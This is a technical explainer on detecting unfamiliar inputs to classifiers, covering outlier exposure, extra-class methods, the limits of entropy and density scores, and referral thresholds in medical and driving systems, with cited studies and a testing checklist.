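Outlier exposure adds the loss term that ordinary training lacks in empty regions, using a set of unfamiliar inputs, the outliers. If p_in is the density of the familiar data, p_out is the density of the outliers, and λ is the weight of the added loss, the best possible output at x is

fₖ(x) = [p_in(x) p(k|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

This formula follows from minimising the combined cross-entropy separately at each input. It depends on the density of the data, unlike the solution for ordinary training.

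Suppose we add outliers to the Gaussian example, spread evenly over the square from −10 to 10 with density 0.0025, and set λ = 1. At (10, 0), the outliers far outnumber the data, so the ideal entropy rises from practically 0 to 1 bit. At the class centre, it rises only from 0.004 to 0.12 bits. At (0, 0), it is still 1 bit, so entropy cannot distinguish this ambiguous point from (10, 0). At (20, 0), where there are no outliers and almost no data, the loss again leaves the output practically undetermined.

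Hein and colleagues used noise as outliers. They scrambled the pixels of training images or generated uniform noise, blurred the results and stretched their contrast. Their first method, CEDA, minimises the usual loss plus

λ E[maxₖ log pₖ(z)]

over noise images z, which pushes down the largest class probability. With λ = 1, half of every training batch is noise.

Their second method, ACET, is the noise training used in their scaling tests. It also lowers the most confident prediction near each noise image. Finding that prediction takes 40 gradient steps for each training batch, so ACET needs much more computation than CEDA. The test images labeled adversarial noise in the table come from a 200-step search with the same limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. The table reports AUROCs in percent, using top-class probability as the score.

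| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 88.3 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial noise | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | Adversarial noise | 0.4 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
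| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial noise | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.8 |

With ordinary training, almost every adversarial noise image got a higher top-class probability than almost every real image. Classifiers trained with CEDA detected the noise they had trained on, but failed to detect adversarial versions of it on every dataset except MNIST. Classifiers trained with ACET detected both almost perfectly. The test used the same limit on pixel changes as the training, so these results do not show that ACET would work against a search that has a larger limit or starts from a different kind of image.

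Neither method reduced accuracy much. The CIFAR-10 error rate was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. The improvement on real photographs was uneven. Noise training helped a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise house numbers as unfamiliar, but not CIFAR-100 photographs, which share more of their structure with the training images. Hein and colleagues also found that classifiers trained this way can still be certain when inputs are scaled up very far.

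### Using other photographs as outliers

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, further trained a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. The network had already learned 19 classes from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street photographs. As outliers, they used 46,751 everyday photographs from the COCO collection that contained no Cityscapes classes, such as people or cars. In each of four rounds of further training, they mixed 297 of these outliers with the 2,975 street scenes.

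They then tested whether entropy could find unexpected objects on the road. On the LostAndFound test set, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.46 to 0.76. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar pixels, the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged fell from 35% to 9%. On the Fishyscapes validation set, the area rose from 0.28 to 0.81, although it has only 30 images.

The average overlap between predicted and true regions, the usual measure of segmentation quality, fell from 0.90 to 0.89. With a weaker network it fell more, from 0.80 to 0.76.

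At an entropy threshold of 30% of the maximum, the retrained network still predicted 8,068 nonexistent objects and missed 191 real ones on LostAndFound. Chan and colleagues added a logistic regression that used each flagged region's size, shape and uncertainty to decide whether it was a real object. This reduced the false alarms to 290 but raised the number of missed objects to 308. They trained it on labelled objects from LostAndFound itself, leaving out one region at a time for testing, so the result partly depends on having suitable labelled examples.

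Chan and colleagues also found that training with the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes as outliers did not generalise well to the other test sets, because those objects were not diverse enough. Similarly, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey, reports that detectors trained on examples labelled as familiar or unfamiliar tend to outperform other detectors, but only with complete, relevant and accurately labelled data.

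Li and colleagues found another drawback of outlier exposure. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using photographs of 597 other classes as outliers. Detection of new classes improved on most test sets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network's accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed fell by more than 10% across their tests. Training a network to be uncertain about many kinds of images can therefore make it less useful on images it could otherwise have classified correctly.

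### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Giving unfamiliar examples their own class avoids using equal probabilities to represent both ambiguity and unfamiliarity. The classifier can split its probability between 4 and 9 for an ambiguous digit, while it assigns most of its probability to the extra class for a picture of clothing. The monitor uses the probability of the extra class instead of the entropy.

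An ordinary extra class has no guaranteed advantage far from the data, because its logit grows linearly with distance like the others. PreLoad, the method introduced in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, gives the extra class the logit

z_{K+1}(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ hⱼ(x)² + b

where all the weights uⱼ are positive. If the features grow without limit, their squares eventually outweigh the linear terms in the other logits.

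In the Gaussian example, we can use the coordinates as features and set both weights to 0.5 and b to −6. The extra logit is then −4 at the class centre (2, 0), where the right-hand class's logit is 4. At (10, 0) the extra logit is 44, compared with 20, so the extra class gets practically all the probability, as it also does at (0, 10). At (0, 0) the two original classes share almost all the probability. Along the horizontal axis, the extra logit overtakes the right-hand class's logit at x₁ = 6, four standard deviations beyond the class centre.

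The guarantee applies only if the features grow. In the left quarter of the input space of the earlier two-unit ReLU network, both hidden units are off and the features stay at zero, so the extra logit is constant there. PreLoad also relies on training with outliers to recognise unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances.

The PreLoad experiments compared several methods on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six more realistic test sets, two of which also contained noise. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. The outliers came from a collection of 300,000 random images.

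| Training data | Test inputs | Ordinary network | Feature density | Outlier exposure | Ordinary extra class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Six other sets | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Six other sets | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
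| CIFAR-100 | Six other sets | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

An ordinary extra class did about as well as PreLoad on the six realistic sets, but its results on scaled noise varied much more between runs. On CIFAR-10, the reported average and error are both 20%, as we would expect if one of the five runs accepted all the noise and the other four accepted none.

Feature density detected scaled noise perfectly but did worse than an ordinary network's top-class probability on the MNIST comparison. The researchers fitted the Gaussians to ordinarily trained networks, and their MNIST network had no residual connections, so they did not test the full DDU method. The results still show that a score can respond correctly at extreme distances but miss many unfamiliar images at ordinary distances.

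Li and colleagues tested how far an ordinary extra class generalises. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. An extra class therefore works best when the engineer can anticipate what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will occur.

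### Whether density and entropy answer the right question

Li and colleagues' criticism also applies to scores based on features. These scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, but an input from a different distribution may not have unusual features. For example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance from the class centres separated dogs from images of the three trained classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

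To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that had seen the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of new classes. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong if taken literally, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. But a detector that has seen no unfamiliar images is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

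Other errors occurred even though the features contained useful information. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them reliably required examples of the images to be detected.

A more accurate density does not necessarily help either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two unit-variance Gaussians, one with mean 0 for familiar data and one with mean 2 for unfamiliar data. Scoring inputs by the correct familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong Gaussian model with its mean far to the left gives 92.1%, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. Distinguishing two known distributions requires the ratio of their densities, but these scores use only a density for the familiar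 data.

This objection matters less if the aim is to find missing data. Many unfamiliar inputs in this example fall where familiar data are common, so a score for missing data should not flag them. A density is the right kind of score for that purpose, but it depends on the choice of features, and a poor choice can hide an empty region.

Some of Li and colleagues' evidence also concerns changes that a classifier should be able to handle. A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted more than 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI, as familiar. Both collections use the same three labels, so confident predictions on SNLI may often be correct. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect such changes or generalise across them.

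They also argue that epistemic uncertainty disappears with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, a Bayesian last layer became less useful for detecting such inputs as they added training data. This is expected for a linear layer on fixed features, because enough data determine all its weights, but it need not hold for a flexible network. In the earlier example of a ReLU network with a gap in its data, no amount of data outside the gap would determine the height of the bump inside it, so the members of an ensemble could still disagree there.

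*Decodable but Not Detectable*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks for similar-looking unfamiliar images, responds to the criticism by tracing one failure to a benchmark that mistakenly included a trained class among the unfamiliar ones. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some apparent failures come from the test rather than the detector. On a different set of benchmarks, the paper found a gap between an oracle and detectors that had seen no unfamiliar examples, which supports Li and colleagues' main argument.

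### Density and entropy with pre-trained features

Larger networks and more varied training data reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks that differed in size and type of pre-training. Even for the largest, a DINOv2 vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle lost more than 5 points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes missing from ImageNet. For each network, the best of six scores based on features, logits or both was worse than the oracle.

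Distance scores had no consistent advantage over softmax scores in these tests. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the top-class probability on the same scale and added them. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on photographs of plants and animals. ViM, a more elaborate combination of features and logits, did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

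One reason is that the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the features of familiar images vary little. Suppose these features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An unfamiliar image displaced by 20 in the first direction is two standard deviations from the centre, while a familiar image displaced by 0.3 in the second is three standard deviations away. The distance is therefore larger for the familiar image, and this kind of error can occur when unfamiliar images differ mainly in the first direction.

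Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that detection steadily improved as they gradually replaced the measured covariance of ResNet-50 features with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally, even though this made the density model less accurate. *Decodable but Not Detectable* independently derives a similar effect.

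## What this means for classifiers in high-stakes use

A hospital that uses predictive entropy to decide which predictions a clinician should review usually sets the threshold on validation cases from the same source as the training data. If 5% of these cases have entropy above the threshold, the system will refer about 5% of similar patients. The threshold does not limit how many unfamiliar patients the system accepts without review, because it was set without data from such patients.

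### From threshold to missed patients

Suppose that a hospital sees 10,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar patients in a year, and that the system refers 5% of the familiar ones. The table compares two cases, one where entropy exceeds the threshold for 80% of the unfamiliar patients and one where it does so for 30%.

| Unfamiliar patients above the threshold | Familiar patients referred | Unfamiliar patients referred | Total referred | Unfamiliar patients accepted without review |
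|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 80 | 580 | 20 |
| 30% | 500 | 30 | 530 | 70 |

The validation data are the same in both rows, so the hospital cannot use them to tell which row applies. The workload is also little help, because the totals differ by 50 and the number of familiar referrals varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 22. The system that misses more unfamiliar patients also creates less work, so it may look more efficient.

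Lowering the threshold until the system refers 20% of familiar patients would mean reviewing 2,000 of them instead of 500. The system would still not refer patients whose predictions have almost no entropy, like the prediction at the point (10, 0) in the Gaussian example.

The harm depends on how often the classifier is wrong about the patients it accepts. If it is wrong about 10% of the 70 unfamiliar patients in the second row, 7 get a wrong result, and if it is wrong about 40%, 28 do.

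### Ordering familiar cases for review

Entropy is useful for choosing which familiar cases to review. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested it on two networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. Referring the 5% of scans with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest from about 96.3% to 98.0%, so that 5% contained about half of all the errors. The study did not test unfamiliar or degraded scans.

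In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) developed networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and tested them on 53,576 photographs. They measured uncertainty mainly by the spread of the predicted probability across dropout runs, but the entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well. When the most uncertain 20% of photographs were referred, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% for random referral.

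A doctor might also hesitate over some of the referred cases. At a threshold of 0.2 on the spread, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients whose two eyes had different diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the accepted ones.

Softmax entropy, calculated with dropout switched off, was much less useful. When the task was to detect even mild disease, referring up to about 30% of photographs by this score gave a lower AUROC than referring them at random. Leibig and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. For example, if a network gives healthy eyes a disease probability of 0.1 and clearly diseased eyes only 0.5, the clearly diseased eyes have the highest entropy and are referred first, which leaves the harder cases to the network.

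An ensemble's disagreement can be a worse guide to errors than predictive entropy. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for five networks that classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. On familiar images, top-class probability ranked errors better than mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement. With two classes, top-class probability gives the same ranking as entropy. The area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better, was 0.031 for top-class probability and 0.045 for mutual information.

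Entropy also ignores the cost of an error. A tie between two harmless diagnoses has the same entropy as a tie between a harmless and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, studied this problem with 39,970 retinal photographs, divided into two safe grades and two critical grades that need treatment. They approximated the contribution of class k to the mutual information by

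Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2μₖ)

where μₖ is the average probability of the class over 30 sampled predictions and Var(pₖ) is its variance. Dividing by the average gives more weight to disagreement about rare classes. A variance of 0.001 contributes 0.01 nats if the average probability is 0.05, but only 0.001 nats if it is 0.5.

Toure and Stephens deferred the 20% of photographs with the highest scores and measured what share of the remaining critical cases the network had labelled safe. It was 40.1% with entropy, 33.9% with mutual information and 30.2% with the larger Cₖ of the two critical grades. Choosing a score that reflects how serious each error is therefore helped, but the network still labelled almost a third of the remaining critical cases safe.

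How much the per-class score helped depended on the model. With Monte Carlo dropout, it was hardly better than mutual information, and the best score was a different one, based on how probability moved between safe and critical grades. A hospital would need to compare scores on the model it intends to use.

### Patients and images from elsewhere

Validation measures how often low-entropy predictions are wrong on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones. Low entropy therefore does not guarantee that an input is familiar or that its prediction is as reliable as those tested in validation.

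Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested this on intensive care records from two data sets, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays) and eICU (38,072 stays). They trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. They left one group of patients out of training at a time, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and then tested whether the models' uncertainty was higher for that group. They measured uncertainty with several scores, including entropy, top-class probability and mutual information.

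Newborns were the only missing group that any of the scores detected reliably, and they differed from the training patients in more features than any other group. Two simple models of the data distribution also failed on many groups. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that these patients were scattered among the training patients, even though many of their measurements differed on average. A group can therefore be absent from training even when the region it occupies contains training data.

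Missing such a group can still matter. For emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the models predicted deaths with an AUROC of 71% to 74%, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network across all patients. The uncertainty scores were barely better than chance for detecting this group. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a hospital might treat several such patients before noticing that the predictions had worsened.

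Corrupted measurements produced a clearer failure. Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and repeated the test with 100 different features. For most models, the AUROC for recognising the corrupted records fell as the factor grew and ended far below 50%. The theorems about ReLU networks predict that certainty increases as the factor grows. But the models of the data distribution recognised the corrupted records, as did an anchored ensemble and a Bayesian network that was poor at predicting deaths.

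The gap between entropy and scores for missing training data persists in more recent models. Toure and Stephens also trained a Bayesian network on MIMIC-III records and tested it on newborns, with an AUROC of 68.8% for top-class probability and 80.2% for mutual information. Newborns had been the easiest group in the earlier study, so this comparison is weak evidence about less distinctive patients.

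Images from a new source can have lower uncertainty than images from the source a classifier was trained on. Leibig and colleagues tested their networks on Messidor, a separate collection of retinal photographs, and on 49,101 photographs of everyday objects. Average uncertainty was lower on Messidor than on test images from the networks' own source. The networks were also more accurate on Messidor, so the lower uncertainty was reasonable as a prediction of errors. The everyday photographs had the highest average uncertainty, but their values overlapped considerably with those of the retinal photographs. Using an autoencoder to reconstruct the networks' features separated the everyday photographs from the retinal ones much more clearly.

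In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained small output layers on the features of RETFound, a network pre-trained on retinal images. On 366 familiar validation images, one of these classifiers missed 3 of the 154 eyes that needed a specialist. Referring the 73 images with the highest entropy left no missed eyes among the rest.

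On 1,878 images from a second data set, the same classifier missed 616 of 844 eyes that needed a specialist. Referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy still left 519 of these eyes missed, so it caught only 97. Referring a random 20% would have caught about 123. The classifier's output layer was designed to respond to distance from the training data, but this design evidently did not help here.

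A Bayesian output layer trained on the second data set gave better results. It missed 129 eyes, and entropy-based referral caught 57 of them, more than twice the 26 expected by chance, leaving 72 missed. Entropy can therefore work on such retinal images when the classifier has been trained on them. Mardhani's study is a single-author preprint with one transfer test. It referred 20% of each data set, so it tests how well entropy ranks the images, not whether a threshold can be carried over unchanged.

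Sadib and colleagues did carry their thresholds over. Their system first sent an image to a radiologist if the ensemble's mutual information was high. For the other images, it recommended a biopsy if the probability of cancer was high, no biopsy if it was low, and a radiologist's review if it was in between. They set the thresholds so that 80% of familiar validation images would pass the first check and at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be for malignant nodules.

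On familiar test images, the system sent 31.1% to a radiologist, and 95.1% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. On 614 images from a second collection, it sent 63.0% to a radiologist, and only 62.4% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. The system flagged many of the new images as difficult, which roughly doubled the share sent to radiologists, but its remaining biopsy recommendations were still much less reliable.

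Part of the decline came from the smaller share of malignant nodules in the second collection, 38.4% instead of 71.5%. If the system had treated benign and malignant nodules as it did before, this change alone would have lowered the 95.1% to about 83%. The rest came from worse predictions, as the system recommended biopsies for 22% of benign nodules, up from 10%.

Abstaining on low-confidence predictions can stop helping. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on images with increasingly severe changes, including cloud and motion blur. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean images, but the benefit fell to zero as severity increased. For the most overconfident networks, withholding them eventually lowered accuracy, because the withheld predictions were more accurate on average than the accepted ones.

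### Objects on the road

Most of the recent evidence from driving concerns the confidence of object detectors rather than their entropy. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a detector may overlook an unfamiliar object or give it a known label with too much confidence. An overlooked object has no box, and therefore no class probabilities from which to calculate entropy. An overconfident label has low entropy. A threshold on each box's entropy therefore does not flag the object in either case.

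*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which Oksuz and colleagues used familiar validation images to choose a threshold for each class. When they tested their detector on a different set of street scenes, most of its errors were missed objects. The review notes that thresholds chosen this way do not guarantee any particular miss rate under new conditions.

Some systems nevertheless use confidence to decide what is familiar. The driving system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) treats high-confidence detections as reliable and familiar, and low-confidence ones as possibly unknown objects that may need further reasoning. Its designers choose the threshold by balancing how many familiar and unfamiliar objects the system classifies correctly. Unlike a threshold set on familiar data alone, this one accounts for unfamiliar objects, but the balance may not hold for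 objects that differ from those used to choose the threshold.

Networks that label every pixel or laser point avoid the problem of missing boxes, because each one has its own class probabilities. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) and *DriveOSS* (2026) both include entropy among the scores they test for unknown objects. Chan and colleagues found that entropy can work considerably better here if the network has also been trained on outliers.

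### Calibration on familiar data

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is measured as an average over the test inputs, so inputs missing from the test don't affect it. The exact Gaussian classifier is perfectly calibrated for its two classes. If patients with a third disease appeared around (10, 0), it would still assign all of them to the right-hand class with almost no entropy.

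Even a test that includes unfamiliar patients may barely reveal that a classifier is overconfident about them. Suppose the classifier is 99% confident in its predictions for 5,000 familiar patients and gets 50 of them wrong, as that confidence implies. If it is also 99% confident for 100 unfamiliar patients but gets half of them wrong, its accuracy across all 5,100 patients is still 98%. The calibration error is about one percentage point for the whole test, but 49 points for the unfamiliar patients.

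Calibration can become much worse on unfamiliar data, as the medical studies show. In the thyroid study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.4% on familiar images to 19.0% on the second collection. For Mardhani's classifier, it rose from 2.9% to 21.7%. Temperature scaling on familiar data does not prevent this, because those data do not show how much the temperature should change for other data.

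Recalibrating with labelled data from the new source can correct the probabilities, but it does not make the predictions accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence estimates on foggy street scenes, although the detector still located objects less accurately because of the fog.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can construct an unfamiliar input with low entropy. Starting from random noise, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the gap between the top two logits, change every pixel slightly in the direction that widens the gap, and repeat. Ordinary training does not prevent the gap from growing on meaningless images.

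Small changes are often enough because an image has so many pixels. Take a linear classifier with two classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing a value by 1 changes the logit difference by 0.001 on average. If the two classes are tied and the attacker changes every value by only 0.05 in the right direction, the logit difference becomes

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 7.5

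The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.007 bits. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel changes as the attacker alters the image, so the attack takes several steps. But in tests by Hein and colleagues, searches of this kind made ordinary networks assign almost all the probability to one class when the input was noise. An attacker who can't see the network's weights may still be able to find such inputs by submitting many variations and watching the output.

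Adding a familiarity score makes the attack harder, but an attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for an input that passes both the entropy and familiarity checks. If someone could gain from fooling the system, its designers need to test it against attacks that target all its checks at once.

### How to test a referral system

A test should cover both uses of the score, finding errors among familiar cases and recognising unfamiliar ones:

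1. **Include ambiguous familiar cases.** Keep images on which experts disagree, and cases near the boundary between two diagnoses, because entropy looks better without them than it will be in use.

2. **Choose realistic unfamiliar cases.** Leave whole groups of patients out of training, as Ulmer and colleagues did, and collect data from other hospitals and devices. Add plausible faults, such as a weight entered in grams. Report each group separately, because good results on one can hide failures on another.

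3. **Fix the threshold before the test.** Set it on familiar validation data and do not adjust it for each new data set. Then count how many unfamiliar cases the system accepts, how many of those predictions are wrong, and how many familiar cases it refers.

4. **Compare entropy with a familiarity score.** Give both the same review budget. For example, if entropy alone refers 5% of familiar cases, compare it with a rule that refers 2.5% for high entropy and 2.5% for low feature density. The combined rule refers at most 5% of familiar cases.

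5. **Keep checking after deployment.** Compare incoming data with the training data, and have people label a random sample of accepted cases as well as the referred ones.

An evaluation needs to report the number of misses alongside the AUROC, because classifiers with the same AUROC can miss very different numbers of unfamiliar cases. Suppose 80 of 100 unfamiliar cases have higher entropy than every familiar case, while the other 20 are distributed like the familiar ones. The AUROC is 90%, and a threshold that refers 5% of familiar cases catches 81 unfamiliar ones. If all 100 instead have entropy just above that of 90% of familiar cases, the AUROC is still 90%, but the same threshold catches none.

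One way to evaluate a detector is to set its threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar points and measure the share of familiar points it also flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) describes this measure as safety-relevant, but engineers can set such a threshold only if they have representative unfamiliar examples.

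A small test leaves considerable uncertainty even when the system misses nothing. If it catches all 30 unfamiliar cases in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 100 in a test of 100, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to cases like those in the test.

Random checks after deployment can reveal cases that no score has flagged. In the second row of the invented example, the system accepts 9,570 patients, of whom 70 are unfamiliar. A random sample of 200 accepted patients has a 77% chance of including at least one unfamiliar patient. Labels are important for these checks because some groups, like the emergency admissions in the intensive care study, may be hard to recognise from the inputs even when the predictions for them are poor.

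### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a message as urgent or routine by comparing the probabilities it assigns to those two words as its answer. If it assigns 1.9% to "urgent" and 0.1% to "routine", rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 95% and 5%. The entropy of the rescaled probabilities is only 0.29 bits, although the model assigned 98% of its probability to other words.

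Teams often cannot tell what lies outside a language model's training data, because the data are extensive and developers often do not publish them. A team can test the classifier on kinds of message it did not use to choose the prompt and threshold, but it may not know whether the training data contained similar messages. Entropy may not identify ambiguity reliably either. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) tested entropy on question answering rather than classification. It detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 52% to 53%, and deliberately damaged ones with 66% to 76%. A score based on how much the answer changed when the model considered possible clarifications reached 60% to 67% for ambiguous questions and 77% to 79% for damaged ones.
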